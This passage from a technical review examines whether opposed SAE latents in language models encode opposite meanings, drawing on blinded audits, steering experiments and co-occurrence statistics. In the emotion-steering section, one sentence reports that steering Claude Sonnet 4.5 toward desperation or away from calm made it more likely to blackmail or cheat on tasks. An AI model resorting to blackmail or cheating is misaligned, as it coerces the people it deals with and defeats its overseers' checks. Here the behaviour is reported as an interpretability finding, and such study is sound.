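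Dense latents may explain part of the problem. Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents have nearly opposite partners, so a list of the most opposed pairs probably includes many of them. The texts that activate a dense latent most strongly are a poor guide to what it does on its other tokens. At layer 20, the two most opposed pairs each include a latent labelled as the beginning of a text or document, which fits the finding that some dense latents track position. Latents that rarely fire are also hard to label, because the labelling model has few examples to work from. The study did not filter its pairs by how often the latents fire, which would have addressed both problems.

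One check on the method compared each latent's encoder direction with its own decoder direction, and the average cosines were between 0.72 and 0.76. This confirms that cosines can detect a strong relation, but it doesn't test the labels.

### How many latents use both signs

The problem is simpler in a signed SAE, because the two sides of a latent have exactly opposite directions by construction. The table shows the share of latents that use both sides in the SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues, by model and site. They counted a latent if it fired with each sign on at least 32 held-out tokens, strongly enough for them to estimate the scale of its activations on each side.

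| Model and site | Signed SAE, 16,384 latents | Signed SAE, 32,768 latents | AbsTopK, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | 28% | 30% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 14% | 8% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 48% | 44% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | 77% | 71% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 32% | 16% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 8% | 4% | 100% |

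(Attention and the MLP are the two parts of each layer, and the residual stream is the running total to which both add their outputs.)

The smaller signed SAE learned more than 12,000 two-sided latents from the MLP output of one layer of SmolLM3-3B, but they may not all be axes of meaning. The 32-token threshold for counting a latent as two-sided is low, since each held-out part of the data had about 1.6 million tokens. Wieciech and colleagues call the number of two-sided latents a measure of how the SAE uses its capacity. The count includes latents shared by unrelated features and misses latents that rarely fire with one of their signs, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of real axes.

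### The blinded audit

To find out what the two sides represent, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 two-sided latents, 25 from each of the six sites. All came from the smaller signed SAEs, with about 64 latents active per token. The sample covered a range of firing rates and balances between the two signs. The researchers fixed the sampling's random seed before looking at any of the texts.

For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages: the eight that activated it most strongly and four chosen at random from the other passages that activated it. Each passage included up to 31 tokens on either side of the highlighted activating token. Two language models then judged each latent independently, without seeing activation strengths or labels. They shuffled the order of the items and the signs of the latents separately for each judge. Each judge described both sides, then classified the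 relation between them as a coherent opposition, a shared domain without opposition, an unrelated pairing or unclear.

The judges also saw several kinds of control items without knowing which items were controls. The most important were 30 random pairings, whose two sides came from different latents. Another 30 were AbsTopK latents, and 30 were nearly antipodal pairs from an ordinary SAE with non-negative latents.

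| Items | Number | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided latents of the signed SAE | 150 | 64% |
| Random pairings | 30 | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 30 | 59% |
| Nearly antipodal pairs from an ordinary SAE | 30 | 63% |

The judges reached a consensus on 135 of the 150 signed latents and found a coherent opposition in two of those 135, or 1.5 percent (95 percent interval 0 to 4.7). They found none in the random pairings. Wieciech and colleagues had registered two versions of the hypothesis that their latents would do better than random pairings, and the data supported neither (p = 0.70 and 0.55). Opposition was also rare in the AbsTopK latents and the antipodal pairs.

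By this measure, the two sides of a latent were no more related than two sides from different latents. The sample was random and the judges did not know which items were controls, so this is the best evidence described here that opposed directions in an SAE seldom have opposite meanings.

It is also easy to find a relation by accident. The judges called only about two thirds of the random pairings unrelated, even though the two sides of each pairing came from different latents. Someone who expects a contrast when inspecting an antipodal pair will probably find one even more often.

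Some of the paper's examples show this risk. Outside the audit, Wieciech and colleagues examined the 64 latents with the strongest activations in each of six SAEs. One latent fires with one sign on sentences about education-reform lobbying, and with the other sign on Murdoch-owned media and product pitches. Another separates the ends of sentences in expository prose from the middle of dialogue. Neither is a pair of opposites, though both can sound like contrasts. Wieciech and colleagues warn that they selected these examples without blinding.

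The same caution applies to the man–woman latent that Zhu and colleagues use to illustrate AbsTopK. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, they number it 15741, so its dictionary has more than 15,000 latents, and one chosen example is little evidence about the others. Their test sentences differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman". They show that the latent distinguishes the two words, but not that its two sides represent men and women in ordinary text. A latent that has one sign on surnames and the other on clothing might pass the same test.

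### What the judges could have missed

The two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

so 0.50 is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. But disagreement could not have hidden a large number of opposites. Even if all 15 latents without a consensus were opposites, the total would be 17 of 150, or 11 percent.

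A more serious problem is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36 percent of the latents. A judge can hardly recognise an opposition between sides it cannot interpret. But opposition would still be uncommon if we counted only these latents, about 54 of the 150, and assumed that they included both opposites. The rate would rise to about 4 percent, with an interval that extends to about 13 percent.

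Another control measured how often the judges recognised an expected relation. Wieciech and colleagues took 12 sets of passages, each from one side of a latent, and split each set in half. The judges found the halves related in nine of the 12 cases. The three failures may be due as much to the latents as to the judges, because one side of a latent can respond to several unrelated things.

Both judges also correctly labelled all four test items that were clear opposites. A judge who missed half of all opposites would get all four right only about 6 percent of the time, so the judges probably recognised more than half of the clear cases. Even if they missed half, the 1.5 percent would rise only to 3 percent, though less obvious opposites may be harder to recognise than the four in the test.

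The small control groups are a greater limitation. The audit included only 30 antipodal pairs of the kind that ordinary SAEs produce, which is enough to rule out that most such pairs are opposites, but not that 5 or 10 percent are. The interval for the share of signed latents judged unrelated is also wide, from 50 to 79 percent, so the audit could have missed a moderate difference from random pairings.

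It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond these SAEs. The audit covered only one middle layer in each of two small language models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The SAEs may also have been too sparse. They had about 64 active latents, whereas roughly 200 worked best in the models tested by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and Zhu and colleagues used 230 for Gemma2-2B and 256 for Qwen3-4B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the latents of an overly sparse SAE to be "highly polysemantic and noisy" ("polysemantic" means responding to several unrelated things). Repeating the audit with that many active latents as in those studies would show whether more sides become interpretable and whether more oppositions then appear.

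### Why training pairs unrelated features

After the audit, Wieciech and colleagues concluded that nothing in the training objective rewards pairs like their example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The SAE puts two features on one latent if doing so helps it rebuild the activations with few active latents. Whether it helps depends on the features' statistics and geometry.

They also calculated the cost of sharing. Suppose two equally important features never fire together, and their directions u and v have length 1 and a cosine c that is zero or negative. The best single direction for a signed latent to cover both lies along u − v. Its squared dot product with each of them is (1 − c)/2, so the share of each feature's squared length that the latent fails to capture is

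1 − (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

This is zero if the directions are exactly opposite and one half if they are perpendicular. For the recipe and baseball latents, whose cosine is −0.92, it is only 4 percent. A signed SAE can therefore merge two features with nearly opposite directions with little loss, whatever the features mean. If it is short of latents, it may also merge features whose directions are less opposed, despite the greater loss.

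According to Wieciech and colleagues, the features that are most anti-correlated in the data end up together. Like competition for dimensions, this hardly narrows the choice for rare features, because each has thousands of almost equally good partners and very few of them are opposites. So it is unsurprising that the judges found the pairs similar to random ones.

A neuron in the language model itself can also respond to unrelated meanings with opposite signs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose most positive outputs are on code with comparison and minus signs and on text about positive and negative quantities, while its most negative outputs are on phrases about time, such as "for many years". No SAE was involved, so sparse dictionary training cannot have caused this pairing. However, this is only one example, and a neuron may respond to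 a mixture of several features on each side.

### The rare exceptions

Wieciech and colleagues consider the few oppositions that the judges found to be genuine axes. Their example is a latent in the residual stream of Pythia-1B that separates concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones. Both judges described this contrast independently.

This opposition differs from the one between hot and cold. "Concrete" and "abstract" divide plural nouns into two classes, so they are closer to complementaries than to the ends of a scale with a neutral middle. Like odd and even, they are the only two classes in their set, so the category account fits this latent equally well. Telling the two accounts apart would require checking whether nouns of intermediate concreteness, such as "meetings" or "songs", fall in order between the two ends.

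### Why the image model looks different

The antipodal pairs that *Into the Rabbit Hull* shows for DINOv2, such as vertical and horizontal lines, look much more like opposites than anything in the Gemma Scope lists. Choosing the best examples to show could be enough to explain this difference. If only 1.5 percent of antipodal pairs in DINOv2 were opposites, as in the audit, a list of 200 pairs would still contain about three good examples. The paper describes many pairs as opposed, which suggests a higher rate, but confirming this would require counting the opposites and comparing antipodal pairs with random pairs in a blind test.

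The rate might also really be higher in an image model, because properties such as brightness, orientation and position vary continuously in both directions, and everyday language has opposite words for their extremes. In DINOv2, three concepts out of 32,000 fire across the whole dataset, and they mark whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. The pair that the study describes as "left vs right" may therefore come from an SAE splitting one horizontal coordinate in two, as happens with dense latents in language models. The mechanism would be the same in both cases, but the two ends of a language model's uncertainty about the next token don't have familiar names like "left" and "right".

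The SAEs also differ in that only the DINOv2 dictionary restricts its directions to weighted averages of real activations. This may make both members of a DINOv2 pair easier to interpret, because neither can be the mere reverse of a common feature, pointing to a region where no activations lie. Pictures may also be easier to judge than text. A person can see at a glance that one set of images shows vertical lines and another shows horizontal ones, but 12 passages of web text can have many things in common, and the judges often could not tell which mattered. Showing judges a random sample of the DINOv2 pairs, mixed with random pairings and without labels, would separate these explanations from the possibility that the published pairs were selected for looking opposed.

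## Do opposed features have opposite effects on the model?

The judges in the blinded audit could seldom name a contrast between the two sides of a latent, but the two sides might still have opposite effects on the model's output. To test this, researchers steer the model by moving its activation vector h along a direction v,

h′ = h + s·v

with a positive s to add the feature and a negative s to subtract it. If the feature is active, a small subtraction weakens it and a larger one cancels it. Beyond that point, the activations move to the other side of zero, where an opposite should appear if there is one.

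If two latents have a cosine of −1, subtracting one is the same intervention as adding the other. Testing whether they have opposite effects therefore means comparing what the model does at the two ends of a single line.

### What the explanations predict

On the antonymy account, subtracting "hot" should give text about lukewarm things and then cold things. On the category account, subtracting "French" should make other languages more likely without favouring any of them, unless the set has only two members. On the competition account, subtracting "recipe" should eventually produce text about baseball, provided that later layers respond to both ends of the line. The by-product account concerns the SAE, so it adds no prediction of its own, and subtraction should produce whatever the network stores on the line.

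Two other outcomes are possible. The feature may disappear, for instance because a later ReLU passes on only positive values along v, so every negative value has the same effect as zero. Or the output may degrade, because ordinary text never produces activations with negative values along v.

An opposite effect therefore doesn't favour the antonymy account over the competition account, but the content that appears at the far end can.

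### The sign-consistency experiment

Wieciech and colleagues measured effects in both directions for 146 of the 150 signed latents from their audit. For each latent they took 12 new passages in which it was active and replaced its activation aᵢ with a chosen value a*:

x′ = x + (a* − aᵢ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction. They used seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, all within the latent's usual range. For each value they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their sign-consistency score compares the changes at the two extremes:

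score = −corr(Δ₊, Δ₋)

Δ₊ and Δ₋ list the changes, with one entry per token. A score of 1 means the tokens that gain at one end lose in proportion at the other. A score of −1 means both ends favour the same tokens.

| What they pushed | Score |
|---|---|
| Signed latents in Pythia-1B (MLP output, attention output, residual stream) | 0.97, 0.92, 0.96 |
| Signed latents in SmolLM3-3B (same order) | 0.80, 0.52, 0.80 |
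| All signed latents pooled | 0.83 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, with pushes of the same length | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Nearly antipodal pairs from an ordinary SAE | −0.38 to −0.71 |

The effects of the signed latents also changed fairly steadily from one extreme to the other. Opposite effects are therefore common among these latents, even though the judges had found only two nameable oppositions in meaning.

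### How much follows from local linearity

High scores are less surprising than they look. For a small push of size s, the change in log-probabilities is approximately

Δ(s) = s·g + s²·q

where g and q each hold one number per token. Reversing the push reverses the first term but not the second. If the two terms are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and both pushes are equally large, the score is

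score = (G − Q)/(G + Q)

where G and Q are the variances of the first and second terms over all tokens. A score of 0.83 then means that effects common to both pushes make up about 9 percent of the variance. For the random directions, they make up 68 to 75 percent.

As s shrinks, Q falls faster than G, so the score approaches 1 for any direction with a first-order effect, whatever the direction represents. The small size of the pushes cannot fully explain the high scores, because random pushes of the same length had negative scores. The model's output is evidently unusually sensitive to the directions of the signed latents. But it could be just as sensitive to a direction whose two ends represent unrelated topics, such as recipes and baseball, and that direction would then also have a high score.

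In the audit, the judges read passages that activate a latent, while the score depends on the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Some latents might have effects with a contrast that can be named but is hard to see in those passages.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, report a result that seems to conflict with the negative scores for random directions. They pushed the activations of two Qwen2.5 models both ways along 50 random directions, by 1, 2.5 and 5 percent of each activation's length. They measured the effect as half the difference between the two opposite pushes in the log-odds of answering "positive" instead of "negative" about a text's sentiment. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the median effect on tweets was 0.027, 0.067 and 0.136, almost exactly proportional to the push. But the subtraction cancels the s² term, so this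 measure would grow in proportion to the push even if most of what each push did were damage common to both directions.

The low scores of the antipodal pairs are harder to explain. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair "does not implement one axis". But two directions with a cosine of exactly −1 do lie on one axis, and pushing along each in turn is the same as pushing a single signed latent both ways, which the experiment also did. Imperfect alignment can't explain the difference either. If the response were linear and equally strong in all directions, a pair with a cosine of −0.9 would score about 0.9.

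Effects common to both pushes must therefore dominate. One possible source is the last normalisation step, which rescales each activation vector to a standard length before the model computes its output. A large push either way along a direction that hardly affects the choice of token could lengthen the vector, so that rescaling shrinks everything else and makes the model less certain. Sun and colleagues found a related mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, where removing one dense latent's direction changed the model's uncertainty much less when they held the rescaling fixed. This explanation is speculative for the pairs in the other two models.

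### Dense pairs whose ends change with the text

In Gemma 2 2B, some dense antipodal pairs have opposed effects but no fixed meanings. The pair mentioned earlier, for example, separates casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text but fires on other topics elsewhere. Another pair separates children's mental health from mentions of a podcast in one text, and a restaurant chain's promotions from its financial figures in another.

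Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions influence what the model writes. They gave it at least 400 tokens of a text and had it continue without steering, then with steering towards each latent of a pair. To steer, they removed the activations' component along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its strength earlier in that text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the phrases that had activated the first latent or those that had activated the second, or whether this was unclear.

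Steering often changed the verdict. For the mental health and podcast pair, 81.5 percent of the changes were towards the latent that the researchers had steered towards. For the 11 pairs with the best results on this test, the table compares the judge's verdicts when it saw phrases from the same text and when it saw phrases from other texts.

| Pairs | Unclear, phrases from the same text | Unclear, phrases from other texts |
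|---|---|---|
| Casino and buyer pair | 4% | 71% |
| Range over 11 pairs | 2–5% | 53–80% |
| Average over 11 pairs | 4% | 69% |

Part of this gap would exist without steering, because the continuation of a text about a casino resembles other phrases from that text. The direction of the changes is better evidence that steering worked. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such a line to track which of two current topics is active, though they can't rule out that its ends have a constant but very abstract meaning. If they are right, a label such as "casino facts" would be correct for only some texts, and the other latent would not represent its opposite in any of them.

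### Subtracting an emotion

Emotions are a good test because many have familiar opposites. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion, averaged its activations over the stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed components that were prominent in neutral text. They calculated which tokens each vector makes more or less likely, ignoring its effects through later layers. The table gives some of the most strongly affected words.

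| Vector | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | excited, excitement, exciting | silence, anger, angry |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement |
| Calm | relax, thought, enjoyed | desperate |
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| Loving | treasure, loved, loving | supposedly, presumably, allegedly |

This calculation is linear, so subtracting a vector swaps its two lists. Subtracting "sad" would favour words of excitement, which is close to an opposite. Subtracting "happy" would favour words of anger rather than sadness, and subtracting "loving" would favour the cautious adverbs of a news report. The words favoured by subtraction usually differ from the original emotion in how pleasant they are, but they often don't express its dictionary opposite.

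One behavioural result gives stronger support for opposition. Sofroniew and colleagues found that increasing "desperate" and decreasing "calm" each made the model more likely to resort to blackmail or cheat on tasks, so subtracting one emotion had a similar effect to adding its opposite. But calm may normally restrain such behaviour, in which case removing it could be enough, even if nothing like desperation takes its place.

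Khan and colleagues found that all eight of their emotion directions shifted the sentiment answer the expected way, once they had removed components common in neutral text. On tweets, joy moved the log-odds towards "positive" by 0.37 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger, and sadness moved them towards "negative" by 0.40 and 0.82. As in the logical validity experiment, there were only two answers, so anything that favours one counts against the other. The measure therefore cannot show whether subtracting joy makes a text sad or just less joyful.

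Text written under steering is more informative. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell joy from anger in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, then steered the model both ways along the resulting directions at three layers. They gave it only the prompt "Write one sentence." Three people who did not know which condition each sentence came from rated 20 sentences per condition for emotional tone (1 very negative, 5 neutral, 10 very positive) and coherence (10 fully natural).

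| Steering | Emotional tone | Coherence | Recognisable English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% |
| Towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% |

The text took on a strongly negative tone but became incoherent, and about 40 percent of its recognisable words were expletives. Equal pushes in opposite directions along the same line therefore reversed the tone but had very unequal effects on fluency. Choi and Weber suggest that steering towards anger moved the activations into a region that ordinary text never reaches, or that the model's later training had made negative emotions harder to express coherently. They also tried combining a direction from joy to neutral with one from neutral to anger. This raised the share of recognisable words to 53 percent but did not improve the coherence rating.

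Every condition steered the model. An assistant asked for one sentence may well write something pleasant without steering, so steering towards joy may have changed the output much less than steering towards anger did. Measuring the asymmetry properly would require a rating of the unsteered output and several steering strengths in each direction.

### Happy and sad in Gemma 2 2B

The online study of Gemma Scope that compared latents with opposite labels also included a small steering trial, using "happy" and "sad" latents from layer 20 and the prompt "How are you?". GPT-4o compared 20 responses per condition with unsteered ones. "Mixed" covers responses that changed from one mood to the other.

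| Change to the activations | Happy | Sad | No clear change | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add happy | 7 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Add sad | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Subtract happy | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Subtract sad | 3 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Add both | 5 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Add sad, subtract happy | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Add happy, subtract sad | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The labels in the last row add up to 19.)

Subtracting the "happy" latent mostly had no visible effect. It produced three happy responses and two sad ones. This fits the study's finding that latents with opposite labels usually have unrelated directions. If "happy" and "sad" are perpendicular, subtracting one does not move the activations towards the other.

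The combinations look stronger, with 12 sad responses instead of 8 and 11 happy ones instead of 7. But with 20 responses per condition, a difference of four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34 for both by Fisher's exact test). Even the difference between adding "sad" and subtracting "happy", 8 sad responses against 2, has a p-value of 0.065. Two sad responses out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 32 percent. The combined push is also longer, by a factor of √2 if the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, so it could have a larger effect even if subtraction had no specific effect. The trial shows little more than that subtracting "happy" does not reliably produce sadness at the strength used.

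### Directions that work backwards

All of these experiments depend on the assumption that adding a direction that detects a concept will produce more of that concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports exceptions in the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Some directions there align well with examples of a concept, yet adding them suppresses the concept and subtracting them promotes it. For example, subtracting such a direction for "formal" would make the text more formal. The two ends of such a direction still have opposite activations and opposite effects, but the end that detects the concept is the one that suppresses it.

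*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the size of the difference in activations between two sets of examples. A researcher therefore can't infer the effect of subtracting a direction from how well it separates those sets.

In protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences, a neuron's effect on the output can be measured numerically. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) found neurons with labels such as "high" and "low" for the same property, and tested whether giving a neuron negative values would reverse its effect. Negative values completely reversed the effect on the GRAVY score, a measure of how strongly a protein repels water. The instability index showed no conclusive change in either direction. For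 molecular weight, negative values of the "low" neurons increased the weight, as expected, but so did negative values of the "high" neurons.

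## Tests that tell the four explanations apart

A cosine near −1 fits all four explanations of an opposed pair, and so do opposite effects on the model's output. To choose between the explanations, a researcher needs tests for which they predict different results. The seven tests below start from a pair of latents, and the table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Antonymy | Categories | Competition | By-product of the SAE |
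|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Co-firing | Apart on single tokens, together in sentences | Often the same | Rarely together at any level, or only as often as chance predicts | Apart on single tokens |
| 2. Shared domain | Both fire in one domain and exclude each other there | The same, as do other members of the set | No common domain, or no exclusion within it | No prediction |
| 3. New dictionary | The line remains; one signed latent can cover it | Each category tends to keep its own latent | The line remains; one signed latent can cover it | The pair disappears with signed latents, or changes with width and sparsity |
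| 4. More dimensions | The line remains | The cosine stays near −1/(K − 1) for K categories | The cosine moves towards 0 | No prediction |
| 5. Scale | Intermediate cases fall in order, close to the line | No order | No order | No prediction |
| 6. Blinded judges | Name an opposition more often than for random pairings | Name a shared domain | Do no better than for random pairings | No prediction |
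| 7. Intervention | Subtracting one end produces the other | Subtracting one member favours all the others | Subtracting one topic produces an unrelated one | No prediction |

The by-product column has many gaps because that explanation concerns the SAE, not the network.

### Step 1: Is the exclusion real?

If two latents fire independently on shares p and q of N tokens, the expected number of tokens on which both fire is

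E = Npq

If two latents fire independently, each on 1 token in 10,000, they should fire together on average 0.01 times in a million tokens and 10 times in a billion. Finding no co-firings in a million tokens is therefore almost no evidence of anti-correlation, because 99 percent of independent pairs would give the same result. In a billion tokens, only about 1 in 22,000 independent pairs would never fire together.

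The chance of seeing no co-firings is e^−E, which drops to 5 percent when E reaches 3. For these two latents, that takes 300 million tokens. Searching a whole dictionary takes more tokens, because some of the 134 million pairs among 16,384 latents will have no co-firings by chance. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of pairs raises the required E to about 22 and the sample to 2.2 billion tokens.

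Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat tokens as independent. A baseball latent may fire 50 times in one article and then not at all in the next thousand. A better baseline pairs one latent's activations in each document with the other latent's activations in a different document, and counts how often the two fire together.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They warn that similarities based on fewer than about ten co-firings may be spurious, but report that using 100 million tokens hardly changed their results. This suggests that 10 million tokens are enough for latents that often fire together. For two latents as rare as those above, however, the expected number of co-firings in 10 million tokens is only 0.1.

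Several measures compare the observed count with the expected one. Let a be the number of tokens on which both latents fire, b and c the numbers on which only one of them fires, and d the number on which neither does. Then

odds ratio = ad / bc

pointwise mutual information (PMI) = log (observed / expected)

The odds ratio is 1 for independent latents and 0 for latents that never fire together, however rare they are. Normalised PMI divides PMI by minus the logarithm of the share of tokens on which both fire. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. The table shows all four measures for latents that each fire on 100,000 of a billion tokens, and so would be expected to fire together on 10 tokens if they were independent.

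| Co-firings | Odds ratio | PMI | Normalised PMI | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −1 | −0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −0.11 | −0.00009 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.14 | 0.0009 |

A single co-firing moves normalised PMI from −1 to −0.11 but hardly changes phi, so a normalised PMI of −1 is a fragile result. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses phi to measure how often latents occur together, and argues that a change in firing rates alone cannot affect phi because it already adjusts for them. This is true for independent latents, whose phi is 0 at any firing rate, but not for mutually exclusive ones, because phi cannot be strongly negative when features are rare.

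The odds ratio is the best of these measures for exclusion, but it needs to be read alongside the expected number of co-firings, E. If two features never fire together in the sample, the true ratio of observed to expected co-firings could still be as high as about 3/E, at the usual 95 percent level. That upper limit is 0.3 for the billion tokens above and 300 for the million.

The researcher should make the comparison separately for tokens, sentences and documents, because the results can have opposite signs. Exclusion on single tokens may be trivial. For example, a latent for the word "hot" and one for "gearbox" never fire on the same token because no token is both words.

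Features may be associated within documents because of where the documents came from. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as present if it fires anywhere in a text. This method recovered combinations planted in only 10 of 1,000 texts, such as Croatian with many emojis. In ordinary web text, it found that latents for questions and answers co-occur with latents for software, because many of the texts came from Stack Exchange, a site where programmers ask each other questions.

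Antonyms appear in the same sentence unusually often, so the sentence is the most useful unit for testing opposites. Features for hot and cold things should not activate on the same token but should often activate in the same sentence, whereas features for recipes and baseball should rarely activate together at any level. The hot and cold pattern is not unique to opposites, because Monday and Tuesday often appear in the same sentence too.

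### Step 2: Do the two share a domain?

Repeating the count within texts about one subject can reverse the result. Suppose that a billion tokens include a million from texts about temperature. Latents for "hot" and "cold" each fire on 50,000 of those million tokens and nowhere else, and they fire together on 40. Over the whole billion, chance alone would give 2.5 tokens where both fire, so they fire together 16 times as often as expected. Within the temperature texts, chance would give 2,500, so they fire together 0.016 times as often as expected. The latents co-occur so often overall because both concern temperature, but they rarely co-occur within the temperature texts because few things are both hot and cold.

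The choice of domain can create exclusion that isn't there. It is tempting to take every token on which at least one of the two latents fires. But if two independent latents each fire on a share p of all tokens, the ratio of observed to expected co-firings within that selection is

p(2 − p)

For latents that fire on 0.4 percent of tokens, this value is 0.008, which looks like near-perfect exclusion. The researcher should choose the domain another way, such as by newspaper section or with a classifier trained without the two latents.

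To test whether two latents are anti-correlated because they represent unrelated topics, the researcher may need text from an unusual domain that covers both, such as articles about the food sold at baseball grounds. If the cooking and baseball latents are active together there as often as chance predicts, they were anti-correlated elsewhere only because few writers combine the subjects. If the latents instead represent members of the same set of categories, other latents in the domain should be anti-correlated with both. For example, a Wednesday latent should be anti-correlated with the Monday and Tuesday latents.

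### Step 3: Does the pair survive a change of dictionary?

The simplest change is to train a second SAE from a different random seed, but even then many latents do not reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of two SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents for Pythia-160M (32,768 latents each) and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B (131,000 each).

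If each feature in a pair has a 30 percent chance of reappearing in a second dictionary, independently of the other, both have only a 9 percent chance of reappearing, so the pair's absence there is weak evidence against it. A more informative test is to find the dictionaries in which one of the features reappears, and check whether it has an antipodal partner there and what that partner responds to.

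The choice of SAE affects this test too. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds for SAEs with the classic sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and less agreement in wider dictionaries. Many latents that did not reappear still had good explanations, so an unstable latent can still be meaningful. The Gemma Scope team also told them that all of its SAEs started from the same random seed, so agreement among those SAEs may overstate how stable a pair is.

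Changing the SAE's width and sparsity helps to detect exclusion that comes from absorption. In an example from *A is for Absorption*, a latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short". A direct test is to train a linear classifier on the raw activations. If it detects the initial S in "short", the exclusion comes from the SAE.

For sets of categories, Dorrell derived when an optimal non-negative dictionary keeps a separate latent for each member, whatever the angles between their directions. If K categories are equally common, it does so when none of them is present on at least this share of inputs:

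(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

For the seven days of the week, the share is 5/12, or about 42 percent. Far more than 42 percent of tokens are unrelated to any day, so a good dictionary should keep seven latents even if some of their directions are opposed.

A signed SAE tests for splitting, though it can fail to merge a pair that does lie on one line. On the 128 synthetic two-sided axes in 512 dimensions mentioned earlier, the signed SAE of Wieciech and colleagues matched an ordinary SAE twice as wide. An ordinary SAE as wide as the signed one failed to recover the negative side of the axes.

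In another of their experiments, 16 antipodal pairs shared a two-dimensional plane. When two or more pairs were active at once, the signed SAE gave fewer than 5 percent of the pairs a single latent that tracked both ends. Crowding is probably the reason, since many combinations of features in a plane add up to the same point. In the 512-dimensional experiment, the signed SAE still merged opposite ends into single latents with about six axes active at once.

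A histogram of the raw activations along the line can be plotted without a dictionary. If most tokens sit near one value and the rest extend both ways from it, the data there are two-sided, and an ordinary SAE has to split them between two latents. If the rest extend only one way, the partner latent may represent only the absence of a feature.

### Step 4: Does it fade when the model has more dimensions?

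The competition account predicts that an opposed pair will separate when the network has room for both features, as the month features did in the toy networks described earlier. Researchers can rarely change only the width of a large language model. They can instead compare models from a family such as Pythia, which share their training data, though these models differ in depth as well as width.

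Comparing networks of only two widths is not enough, because the comparison could measure one group of features after its geometry has changed and another before. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the features for the months became almost perpendicular as the networks grew, at a width where those for Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order.

Training the same model again from a different random seed also helps. If competition paired two rare features arbitrarily, each should be paired with a different feature in the second model, whereas "hot" should be opposed to "cold" in both.

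A pair of features that stays opposed at every width may represent a quantity that the network computes with, but a category set with only two members should also keep its opposed directions at every width. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network placed the numbers on circles, even though no pair of numbers appeared twice in the data. Keeping only the circles' coordinates left its accuracy at 94 percent, while removing only those coordinates reduced it to 3 percent. A similar removal could show whether a language model needs its hot–cold line to answer questions about temperature.

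### Step 5: Is there a scale?

Let h and c be a model's average activations on "hot" and "cold" in matching sentences, such as "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold". For another word with activation x, the position along the line and the distance from it are

t = (x − c) · (h − c) / ‖h − c‖²

r = ‖x − c − t(h − c)‖ / ‖h − c‖

"Cold" is at t = 0 and "hot" is at t = 1. "Lukewarm" should be near 0.5, with "cool" below it and "warm" above. The distance from the line, r, is also needed because a point can have t near 0.5 without lying between the two ends. In the triangle described earlier, green has t = 0.5 on the line from red to blue, but its r is 0.87. Real words never have an r of 0, because they differ in more than temperature. The r values of synonyms of "hot" and "cold" indicate how much distance to allow.

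Word pairs that weren't used to find the line should also fall in the right order along it. Ten new pairs would all do so by chance about once in 1,000 trials. The pleasant word should be at the warm end in some pairs, such as "cosy" and "freezing", and at the cool end in others, such as "scalding" and "refreshing". Otherwise, a line that separates good from bad would also pass the test.

Negation tests whether the network treats a pair as contraries. If it does, "The soup is not hot" should move the activations from t = 1 towards the middle, without reaching the cold end. "Alive" and "dead" have no middle ground, so "The animal is not alive" should move the activations all the way to "dead". "The meeting is not on Monday" should not move them towards Tuesday more than towards any other day. The full stop is a better place to read the activations than the word "hot", where they will strongly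 reflect that word.

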